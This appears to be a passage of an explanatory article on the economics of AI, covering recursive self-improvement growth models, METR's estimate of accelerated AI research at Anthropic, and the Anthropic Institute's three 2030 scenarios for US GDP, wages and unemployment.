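A is the stock of ideas. For a whole economy, economists infer it from productivity. For AI software, it is the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. R is the research input, meaning researchers, equipment and computing, and ν is a constant set so that the equation matches the starting growth rate.

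The exponent λ measures how much faster ideas arrive when more people look for them at once. At λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the pace. At λ = 0.5, it raises the pace by only 41 percent, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that λ cannot stay constant as automation multiplies the number of researchers, because a problem can be split into only so many useful parts. Its author still expects automated research to bring a technological explosion. Science already shows early signs of crowding. A study cited by Bazzichi and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by nearly 5 percent.

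The most important parameter is β, which measures how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. The usual estimate for the American economy, from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is 3.1. At that value, and with λ at 1, an economy that has doubled its productivity needs 8.6 times as much research to keep growing at the same rate. Korinek and colleagues use 2.86 because they measure ideas and research in slightly different units. In their scenario without AI, the stock of ideas grows by 1.67 percent a year only because research spending grows by 4.8 percent a year, faster than GDP.

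### When research speeds itself up

Now let AI do all of the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

When AI does all the research, each improvement raises the growth rate only if λ/β exceeds 1. If the ratio is below 1, growth slows down. If AI does only a fraction Γ of the research tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, the condition for accelerating growth becomes Γ × λ/β > 1.

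In GATE's software equation, λ is 0.14 and β is 0.32, a ratio of 0.44, which is on the slow side. If AI did all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency would take 13 percent longer than the one before. Ten doublings would take almost 19 years if the first took one year. Adding the missing loop to GATE would therefore speed up its software progress, but with these parameters the loop alone could not keep that progress from slowing.

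In a case on the fast side, λ is 1 and β is 0.5. The first doubling again takes a year, the second eight and a half months and the third six months. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 3.4 years, which mathematicians call a singularity.

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that full automation may or may not lead to one. They also distinguish an intelligence explosion, in which ability becomes infinite in finite time, from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without more people or chips. Such an acceleration is easier to reach and could end after a few years, because λ and β can change.

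No real process runs through infinitely many doublings. In the fast example, the eleventh doubling would take about 11 days, less time than companies need to train a large model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that a singularity requires the time for one trip around the loop to shrink rapidly toward zero. If it doesn't, progress can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, adds that frictions in finite systems usually bend such curves into an S-shape long before the singularity. Nobody knows how capable AI would be when that happened.

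### Davidson's takeoff model of 2023

Tom Davidson made an early attempt to quantify this loop in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The most important input to his model was the effective compute needed to train an AI system that can do all cognitive tasks, and his best guess was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. Another input was how much less compute it would take to train AI that can do 20 percent of those tasks, which he estimated at about 10,000 times less. Users of the model also set how quickly spending on chips could grow and how much research would improve chips and software.

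Davidson measured takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His central estimate was about three years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year over the past decade. At that pace, it would take four years to grow 10,000-fold. In Davidson's model, growing investment and partly automated research shortened the time between the two levels of AI.

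The estimate covered what AI could do but not how fast GDP would grow. It also depended heavily on two amounts of compute that nobody could measure. GATE later built the compute gap into a model of the full economy, while Davidson's own later papers focused on the returns to research.

### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general treatment of the loop. It replaces the single stock of ideas with a network of research sectors, each with its own diminishing returns. Better software helps engineers design chips, better chips run more AIs that do software research, and both help people invent things in other fields. Growth becomes explosive if these links, together with the extra research that a richer economy can pay for, outweigh the diminishing returns.

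Two sectors are enough to show how this lowers the bar. Let r be the ratio λ/β in each sector, and let Γ be the share of its research that AI does. AI's research capacity depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so a gain in either one feeds both sectors. Growth then accelerates without limit if

Γ_software × r_software + Γ_chips × r_chips > 1

Take a ratio of 0.8 for software, so that fully automated software research would fizzle out alone. Chip design has suffered much less from diminishing returns, and a ratio of 5 is a reasonable illustration. Automating just over 4 percent of chip research is then enough to push the sum above 1. If AI could do only half of the software research, it would have to do 12 percent of the chip research. (These ratios are for illustration and do not come from the paper.)

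Davidson and colleagues calibrate the paper's simulation to trends in AI progress. When they automate all software research and 5 percent of research in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. The 5 percent is enough only because software research is fully automated. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent, as Lermen (2026) reports. If Clark were right about the date and the simulation about the rest, the model would reach the singularity, where its equations break down, by the end of 2034. The equations are a poor guide to the economy shortly before that point because they contain no S-curve.

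The economic loop matters as much as the technological one, as Korinek and Suh's condition for infinite output shows in the version of their model with automated research. In a single-sector economy with β at 3.1, automating all research gives a ratio of 0.32, far below the threshold. But better technology also makes it worth adding capital, which raises output and funds more research. This effect strengthens as machines take over more of production, and growth explodes once they do about 68 percent of it.

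Research can still drive very fast growth while some of its tasks need humans, provided automation advances fast enough. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and human researchers move to the tasks that remain, each halving of the human share of tasks quadruples the ceiling on research output. Growth can therefore be very fast if the share halves every year, but if it gets stuck at 10 percent, the ceiling stays fixed and diminishing returns slow progress again.

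### Why the Anthropic Institute model shows so little

Korinek co-wrote both the network paper and the Anthropic Institute model, but research has little effect in the Anthropic Institute model. In its most extreme scenario, research input in 2030 is 0.28 log points, or 32 percent, above the path without AI, while the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher. If the gap in research input lasted, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent higher, because each 1 percent of extra research eventually raises it by 0.35 percent (1/2.86).

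The gain is slow because the extra research raises the growth rate of ideas, and the stock of ideas takes time to build up. In the ideas equation, a 32 percent increase in research raises that growth rate by 32 percent, from 1.67 to about 2.2 percent a year. After a full year at the higher rate, the stock is only about half a percent larger than it would otherwise have been, and in the scenario most of the increase in research comes shortly before 2030. As ideas accumulate, β also begins to lower the growth rate again. With these parameters, the economy takes about 13 years to get halfway to the 10 percent gain.

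In this model, AI increases research only by making the economy richer. The government spends a given share of GDP on research, so 32 percent more GDP buys 32 percent more research. Adding ten percentage points to the growth rate of ideas would take seven times as much research as there would be without AI, and no plausible rise in GDP by 2030 would pay for that. In the network model, research capacity grows along with software and chips, so it can rise sevenfold long before GDP does. This difference is probably the largest source of the gap between the two papers' results.

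The Anthropic Institute model also doesn't let research improve AI's abilities, so users who expect AI to improve itself have to enter a larger productivity gain per task. This can capture some of the missing feedback, but users can't tell from the model whether the gain they enter is consistent with the research behind it. The model also excludes advances in robotics, so physical research tasks remain a bottleneck.

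The Anthropic Institute model also stops in 2030, while a simulation that starts in 2026 and takes six years to explode would do so in 2032. The model's small research effect may be close to right for the years up to 2030, unless AI companies automate software research very soon.

### Whether scarce compute stops a software-only acceleration

The fastest scenarios involve a software-only acceleration, in which AI improves its own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. This would not require new factories or power plants. But AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

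Scarce tasks can limit research speed just as they limit output. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. Suppose each accounts for half of research costs, and thinking becomes free and unlimited. With a σ of 0.5, automation would double a company's research speed, after which progress would slow as ideas became harder to find. With a σ of 1 or above, additional thinking could increase research speed without limit.

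However, better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If training a test model takes half as many operations, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Thinking and experiments then grow together, so neither becomes scarce relative to the other, and the original condition of λ greater than β applies whatever σ is. This argument fails if useful experiments have to be about as large as the newest models, because a fixed stock of chips then can't run more of them. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how often a result from a small model still holds for a large one.

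Cunningham and colleagues caution that past progress in algorithms may have depended on the rapid growth in computing power that accompanied it, and that human judgment would remain a bottleneck if AI lacked a good researcher's taste in problems. AI with better taste, however, could learn more from each experiment, which would in effect raise σ. Public data cannot settle the matter. The biggest unknowns they list include how quickly algorithms improve inside the companies and how research spending divides among staff, data, experiments and running AI.

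Scarce compute is a stronger objection to an explosion within months than to one within several years. In the network model, automated research improves chips and economic growth funds more of them. If experiments are the bottleneck, progress slows to the pace at which companies can expand their computing, which in recent years has been very fast compared with any other industry.

### Research speed at Anthropic and OpenAI

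In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI research was to a self-sustaining acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculated that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9 percent per point since the first coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that gain would make research 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase required. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they think the gain per point has been rising.

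Two months later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

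The range around that estimate is wide. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

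Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The finding is still the best available, because METR saw data on unreleased models that no public benchmark covers.

Research keeps accelerating only if each generation of AI adds more speed than diminishing returns take away. A doubled pace is not enough to show that this will happen. If today's AI and the next generation each make research twice as fast as people alone could, progress stays at the new speed. This is like the distinction between a level effect and a lasting rise in the growth rate, but applied to the speed of research instead of economic output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within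 a year. The evidence from Anthropic covers too short a period to establish whether it does.

Cotra also concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. On November 10 Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

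OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working without help, completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on agents.

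These success rates do not translate directly into research speed, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to find and repair the failures. If the tasks are complements, the hardest ones also matter more than the average success rate indicates, so a company whose agents watch every training run perfectly could still have to wait for people to write the code. The doubling in seven months is more informative than the level, since the network model's fast results depend on how quickly the human share of research shrinks. Those results also assume full automation of software research, which requires far more than a 46 percent success rate on tasks of a few hours.

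### Faster AI and faster GDP growth

AI becomes more powerful through better hardware and more investment as well as better software. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade, better hardware multiplied effective compute by about 1.5 a year, growing investment by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, for a combined factor of about 11. If algorithms improved twice as fast, multiplying efficiency by 9 a year instead of 3, the combined factor would be about 34. A 10,000-fold increase would then take 2.6 years instead of 3.8. Doubling the speed of software research would therefore cut the time to reach a given level of AI by about a third, but it wouldn't directly make firms adopt it.

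Automating AI research might not improve the abilities that firms need. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making a training program run faster, from the broad ones that most of the economy depends on. AI could become excellent at optimizing its own code, which gives instant feedback, while improving slowly at managing a building site, which requires real-world data. Much of METR's evidence likewise concerns tasks with clear answers. If only narrow capabilities accelerate, the change could be dramatic inside AI companies but have little effect on GDP.

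If AI becomes broadly capable, it can raise GDP by doing existing work or by speeding up research in other fields. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, expect both effects to be large once abundant AI spreads through the economy. But research on drugs, materials or crops also needs laboratories and time. If physical work makes up half of this research and σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical work, is 0.5, free and unlimited thinking would double the pace of research, provided that nobody changes jobs. With the Anthropic Institute's parameters, this would raise growth from 2 percent a year to about 3.7 percent at first. Diminishing returns would then bring growth back down, leaving the economy roughly 27 percent more productive after several decades than it would otherwise have been. Double-digit growth through research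 would require machines to take over much of the laboratory work too, or to produce far more of everything else.

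## Three scenarios for the US economy in 2030: the Anthropic Institute model

The Anthropic Institute's model can produce double-digit growth with almost no contribution from research. In its extreme scenario, AI takes over office work so quickly that the US economy is growing by 15 percent a year at the start of 2030. The two milder scenarios are called modest and substantial. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory published the model in September 2026.

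Korinek and colleagues chose the three scenarios to span the published estimates. The modest scenario puts 2030 GDP 1.6 percent above the path without AI, slightly more than Acemoglu's estimate. The substantial one adds 8.3 percent, in line with what banks and consultancies projected in 2023. The extreme one adds 32.4 percent, closer to what models of AGI such as GATE project.

### Tasks and workers

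The model divides each task into instances, or single performances of it. AI takes over tasks instance by instance, so one law firm may review its contracts with AI while another still pays lawyers to read them. The instances combine into GDP through the CES formula, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.5. The same value applies between an AI's review and a lawyer's review of similar contracts, where it seems low because a client might hardly be able to tell the two apart.

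The model divides workers into two groups. The cognitive group covers management, professional, sales and office jobs, which make up 62.4 percent of employment. The other group covers all remaining occupations, including construction workers, drivers and electricians. AI affects only cognitive work, so it can never do more than 62.4 percent of what people do today. The split is coarse. It puts registered nurses in the cognitive group, although Anthropic's web page for the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, names nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into.

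### The five AI inputs

Five numbers describe AI in each scenario:

- The affected share m is the fraction of the economy's work that AI can do or speed up, weighted by what employers paid for that work before AI.
- The diffusion share d is the fraction of that work for which people actually use AI, so m × d is the fraction of all work done with AI.
- The gain a is the log fall in the cost of each piece of work done with AI.
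- The automation share ψ is the fraction of AI-performed work that AI does alone. Workers do the rest with AI's help.
- The reinstatement ratio ρ is the number of new human tasks that appear for each task AI automates.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 | Basis for the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share (m) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% | Use of Anthropic's AI, Claude, at work |
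| Diffusion share (d) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | Census Bureau surveys of firms |
| Gain (a), in logs | 0.30 / 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Field trials and leading firms |
| Automation share (ψ) | As in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% | How people use Claude |
| Reinstatement ratio (ρ) | As in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | US history since 1947 |

The starting value of m is the share of each occupation's working time spent on tasks for which people make significant use of Claude. It averages 22 percent in cognitive occupations and 1 percent in the others. The overall starting value of 14 percent is probably too low for mid-2026, because tasks where Claude only assists a worker count half and the data date from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, but Korinek and colleagues set d at 10 percent because these firms use AI for few of their tasks.

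A gain of 0.30 cuts the cost of a piece of work by 26 percent, a gain of 0.45 by 36 percent, and a gain of 0.80 by 55 percent. In an earlier study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic researchers estimated a gain of 1.6, which would make workers about five times as productive. The model starts at roughly a quarter of that figure and reaches half of it by 2030 in the extreme scenario.

About half of Claude app use already looks like delegation, as does about three quarters of use through Anthropic's interface for programmers. The values for ρ draw on a study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987 and appeared about half as fast over the next 30 years. The modest scenario continues that slower pace, while the extreme scenario assumes that no new tasks appear.

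All of the 2030 values are assumptions. The values of m span the range of tasks that an earlier study rated as feasible for language models, but nothing comparable constrains d.

The affected share and the diffusion share both follow S-shaped curves, and their product surges very late. In the extreme scenario, AI does 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026, about 7 percent at the start of 2028, 17 percent a year later and 30 percent at the start of 2030. The increase during 2029 alone is about nine times the entire mid-2026 share.

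Korinek and colleagues' projections stop at 2030. If the same curves continued, AI would take on another 12 percent of the economy's work in 2030, 9 percent in 2031 and 5 or 6 percent in 2032, as less office work remained to automate. Growth of 15 percent would then be the peak of a one-time rise in the level of output, unless robots or ever larger gains per task prolonged it.

### Why GDP rises more than productivity

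For the substantial scenario, Korinek and colleagues work out the rise in total factor productivity (TFP) as follows:

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

The first number is labor's share of income, because AI cuts only the cost of work that people used to do. The others are m, d and a. Multiplying them gives a rise of about 3 percent. The exact equations give 2.9 percent, because the multiplication slightly overstates large gains.

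A given cost saving raises TFP by the same amount whether AI replaces a lawyer or helps her work faster, so the automation share does not appear in this calculation. But it matters a great deal for GDP. When AI takes over a contract review, the firm pays for computing instead of the lawyer's time, even if the saving is small. Automation therefore makes firms want more capital. GDP rises as they get it, because once the lawyer finds other work, the economy has both her labor and the new machines.

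Standard growth accounting shows how much this adds:

GDP gain ≈ TFP gain + capital's share × capital gain − labor's share × fall in employment

In the substantial scenario, TFP contributes 3.1 points to the GDP gain. The capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI, which adds about 5.4 points, and higher unemployment subtracts about 0.5. The total is 8.0 log points, or 8.3 percent. If workers kept doing all of this work themselves, with AI's help, the model's equations would give a GDP gain of a little under 5 percent.

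In the extreme scenario, TFP contributes about 13 log points and extra capital about 21, while unemployment subtracts about 5. Most of the 32.4 percent gain therefore depends on a rapid expansion of the capital stock, and new ideas contribute almost nothing by 2030.

### Results for 2030

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
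| GDP growth over the past year, in logs | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, relative to no AI | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
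| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Growth of 15.4 percent in logs is 16.6 percent in ordinary terms. If it lasted, the economy would double every four and a half years. At 2025 prices, GDP in 2030 would be $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one.

The modest gain amounts to about ten extra months of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario, GDP grows faster than the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The labor share falls by about four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as in the four decades after 1980. Typical answers in the Anthropic Institute's survey of American adults imply an economy close to this scenario.

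In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because 45 percent of an economy 32 percent larger is about 60 percent of the economy without AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, emphasizes this result because it means a falling labor share need not reduce labor income.

Total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31 percent, counting both lost jobs and lower wages, while workers in other occupations gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. The owners of capital receive the entire increase in GDP, which raises their income by 81 percent. Korinek and colleagues calculate that fully compensating cognitive workers would cost about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the country spends on Social Security and Medicare together.

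Wages diverge because displaced workers cannot easily change occupations. As office work becomes cheaper, demand rises for work that complements it, such as construction, but few programmers can become electricians within a year or two. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job move between the two groups of occupations. In the modest scenario, switching is as hard as in normal times. A displaced worker's search outside her own group is about half as effective as normal in the substantial scenario and a quarter as effective in the extreme one.

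The split of losses between lower pay and unemployment depends on how fast wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that the wage in cognitive occupations closes half of the gap to its market-clearing level each year. In the extreme scenario, if the wage adjusted immediately, it would fall by 42 percent, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If it closed only a tenth of the gap each year, it would end up 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. GDP is less sensitive to this assumption, gaining 36.6 percent with immediate adjustment and 29.2 percent with the slower adjustment.

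### The supply of capital

The capital supply elasticity ε is the percentage by which the capital stock rises when its rental rate rises by 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues set it to 3 and repeat the calculation with other values.

| Relative to no AI | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 6 | Unlimited supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: GDP | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
| Substantial: average wage | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
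| Extreme: GDP | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Extreme: average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Extreme: capital stock | +33.5% | +56.3% | +67.1% | +82.2% |

The GDP gain in the extreme scenario doubles from one end of the range to the other, and the average wage can rise or fall. When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it and capture more than the entire productivity gain, so the average wage falls. When capital is plentiful, its price stays the same and the productivity gain goes to workers.

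An ε of 3 is hard to reconcile with the extreme scenario. The model's capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so 56 percent more capital would cost about two years of GDP, or $66 trillion. To add it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, the country would have to invest an average of about $19 trillion a year, more than half of current GDP, on top of ordinary investment. Even with ε at 1, the extra capital would cost about $11 trillion a year.

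Korinek and colleagues concede that 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. This is reasonable for the substantial scenario, which needs about $16 trillion, but in the extreme scenario foreigners would have to finance American investment on an enormous scale. People who expect to be much richer soon also have less reason to save now, which would make capital scarcer still, and the model does not include this effect. A GDP gain of around 21 percent therefore seems a better guide than the main result of 32 percent, even if every assumption about AI is right.

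Scarce capital can also make a fairly ordinary scenario bad for workers. In one variant, AI is as capable, as widely used and as productive as in the substantial scenario. But it does 90 percent of its work alone, no new tasks appear, displaced workers have as much trouble finding jobs as in the extreme scenario, and ε is 1. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but labor income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the economy's gain.

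### Comparison with GATE

The extreme scenario and GATE both include a figure of 30 percent automation, but they measure it differently. In GATE, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. As Potlogea and Ho point out in a note about full automation, that figure counts the tasks AI is capable of doing, whether or not it does them. In the extreme scenario, AI is capable of doing 50 percent of work and does 30 percent.

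| Model and version | Work AI can do | Work AI does | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute, substantial | 30% | 12% | 5.4% |
| Anthropic Institute, extreme | 50% | 30% | 15.4% |
| GATE, default | 30% | Wherever it pays | Above 20% |
| GATE, three frictions | 40% | Wherever it pays | 12% |

The substantial scenario is therefore the right one to compare with *GATE* on AI capability, and its growth is about a quarter of *GATE*'s. Slow adoption explains much of the difference. In the substantial scenario, people use AI for only 40 percent of the work it can do. If they used it for all of it, the GDP gain would be about 25 percent under the model's equations, before counting unemployment. In *GATE*, the planner uses AI on a task as soon as the benefits exceed the costs.

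The models also differ in how much each automated task adds to output. In the Anthropic Institute model, AI reduces the cost of a task by 36 percent in the substantial scenario and 55 percent in the extreme one. In GATE, automating a task can greatly increase the labor available for it, because the planner can assign it many digital workers. Automation in GATE also requires no robots, and displaced people move to other tasks immediately by default.

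Whether displaced workers can move to new work matters enough to reverse which model projects faster growth. With its three frictions, GATE projects growth of 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, less than the extreme scenario's 15.4 percent. Displaced workers never find other tasks in that version of GATE, but some do in the Anthropic Institute model. We can't infer from either figure what growth to expect at 30 percent automation, because growth also depends on how quickly the economy got there. GATE also covers the whole world, where many more people do physical work than in the US.

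### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues exclude rapid advances in robotics, which is their main reason for stopping at 2030. Capable robots would raise output further, but they would also compete for the construction and repair jobs that displaced office workers need. In the extreme scenario, the 33.6 percent wage gain outside cognitive work depends on robotics not advancing rapidly.

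The model also assumes there are buyers for everything the economy can produce, even with unemployment at nearly 12 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, notes that job losses would normally reduce consumer spending, which would further damage the economy. Leaving this out probably makes GDP too high and unemployment too low in the extreme scenario. But the model also ignores the extra demand from building data centers, which can raise GDP before AI has made anyone more productive.

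The model also omits business cycles, financial crises, catastrophes caused by AI, and government responses such as restricting AI or helping displaced workers retrain. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* adds political opposition to data centers and demands to pause AI development to the list. Each of these could slow the growth of m or d, but a user can represent them only by entering lower numbers.

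### Objections from the reviewers

Eighteen economists commented on an early draft, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Ben Moll and Pascual Restrepo. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Several said AI might raise the return on capital, and several said wages in the most affected occupations might diverge from wages elsewhere. Korinek and colleagues added both effects.

Reviewers raised other objections that remain open. Some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. The investment it requires supports that view, and Anthropic says the scenario would probably need AI that improves itself. Others thought the modest scenario understates what is already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, the subject of the previous section.

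Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. They shrink in the model because σ is set at 0.5, so a 10 percent fall in the cost of a task raises demand for it by only about 5 percent, and firms need fewer people even where AI only helps them. If σ were above 1, demand would grow faster than productivity, and an occupation whose workers use AI as an aid could expand. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1. Changing σ would alter the employment results more fundamentally than the GDP results.

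Reviewers also objected that the model doesn't follow individual workers. Everyone in a group earns the same wage, so a displaced manager who becomes an electrician immediately earns what experienced electricians earn. Studies of past layoffs find that displaced workers who find new jobs take pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent, with the largest losses among those who change occupation. The model therefore understates displaced workers' losses.

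### An AI company's scenarios

Anthropic sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in how important people think AI will be. Two of the five starting values come from data on the use of its own product. There is little sign that this pushed the starting values upward, since Korinek and colleagues count assisted work at half and use only a quarter of the productivity gain estimated from Claude conversations. Choosing the values for 2030 was a larger judgment. The equations are public, and readers who disagree with those choices can change the inputs online.

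Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the three scenarios and say they cannot yet rule any of them out. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) reports them as saying that AI experts tend to expect a faster spread of the technology than economists do. That disagreement is mostly about the value of d.

Jack Clark, who leads the institute, combines the two views. Nolan reports that he expects AI to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume. None of the three scenarios describes that future, because m and d rise together from one scenario to the next. With the extreme scenario's affected share of 50 percent and the modest scenario's diffusion share of 20 percent, AI would do 10 percent of the economy's work in 2030, slightly less than in the substantial scenario.

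## What delays growth after AI becomes capable

Clark expects AI to improve quickly but spread slowly. How much that would hold back growth depends on how long firms take to adopt AI, reorganize work around it, build the data centers and machines it needs, and find buyers for the extra output.

The Anthropic Institute model represents adoption with an S-shaped curve, and a simple version of the curve shows how much delay matters. Suppose AI would eventually raise output by a log gain of G, and that output rises in step with the use of AI. If use takes T years to climb from 10 to 90 percent, growth peaks when use reaches 50 percent. At that point AI adds about

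1.1 × G / T

to the yearly growth rate. The table shows peak growth, including 2 percent a year that would happen without AI.

| Years for use to climb from 10% to 90% | AI eventually raises output by half | AI doubles output | AI multiplies output by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.5% | 19% | 45% |
| 10 | 6.6% | 10% | 22% |
| 20 | 4.3% | 6.0% | 11% |
| 30 | 3.5% | 4.6% | 8.2% |

If AI doubles output, growth reaches double digits only if adoption takes ten years or less, and then only around the midpoint of adoption. With slower adoption, growth can still reach double digits if AI eventually raises output by more.

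### How fast firms adopt AI

According to the economic historian Warren Devine, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machines in American factories in 1899 and roughly 80 percent in 1929. Other technologies also spread slowly. AEI's *The Economics of AI and the Impending Robot Takeover Part I* recounts that tractors spread through the Wheat Belt in the 1920s but became common in the Corn Belt only in the 1930s. AT&T still used some manual switchboards decades after the number of telephone operators peaked in the 1930s.

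AI is spreading faster. The share of American businesses using it in any business function rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If adoption follows an S-curve at that pace, going from 10 to 90 percent of firms will take about nine years. The pace also fits the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, which assumes a diffusion share of 40 percent at the start of 2030. If that share followed the same S-curve from 10 percent in mid-2026, it would reach 39 percent by then.

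These data cover less than a year, and the survey has changed. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods and services, and the share of firms saying yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Firms seem to predict their own adoption fairly well. Between 20 and 23 percent expected to be using AI within six months (Census Bureau 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*), slightly below the share that were using it by October.

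Firms that use AI may use it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow" because in most of the occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers do.

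Adoption may also slow after a fast start. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a model that compares the cost of an AI system with the wages it would save. Firms first automate the tasks where the savings exceed the cost. They automate the rest only when AI becomes much cheaper or new business models emerge, so the second phase takes longer than it would on an ordinary S-curve.

### Reorganizing the work

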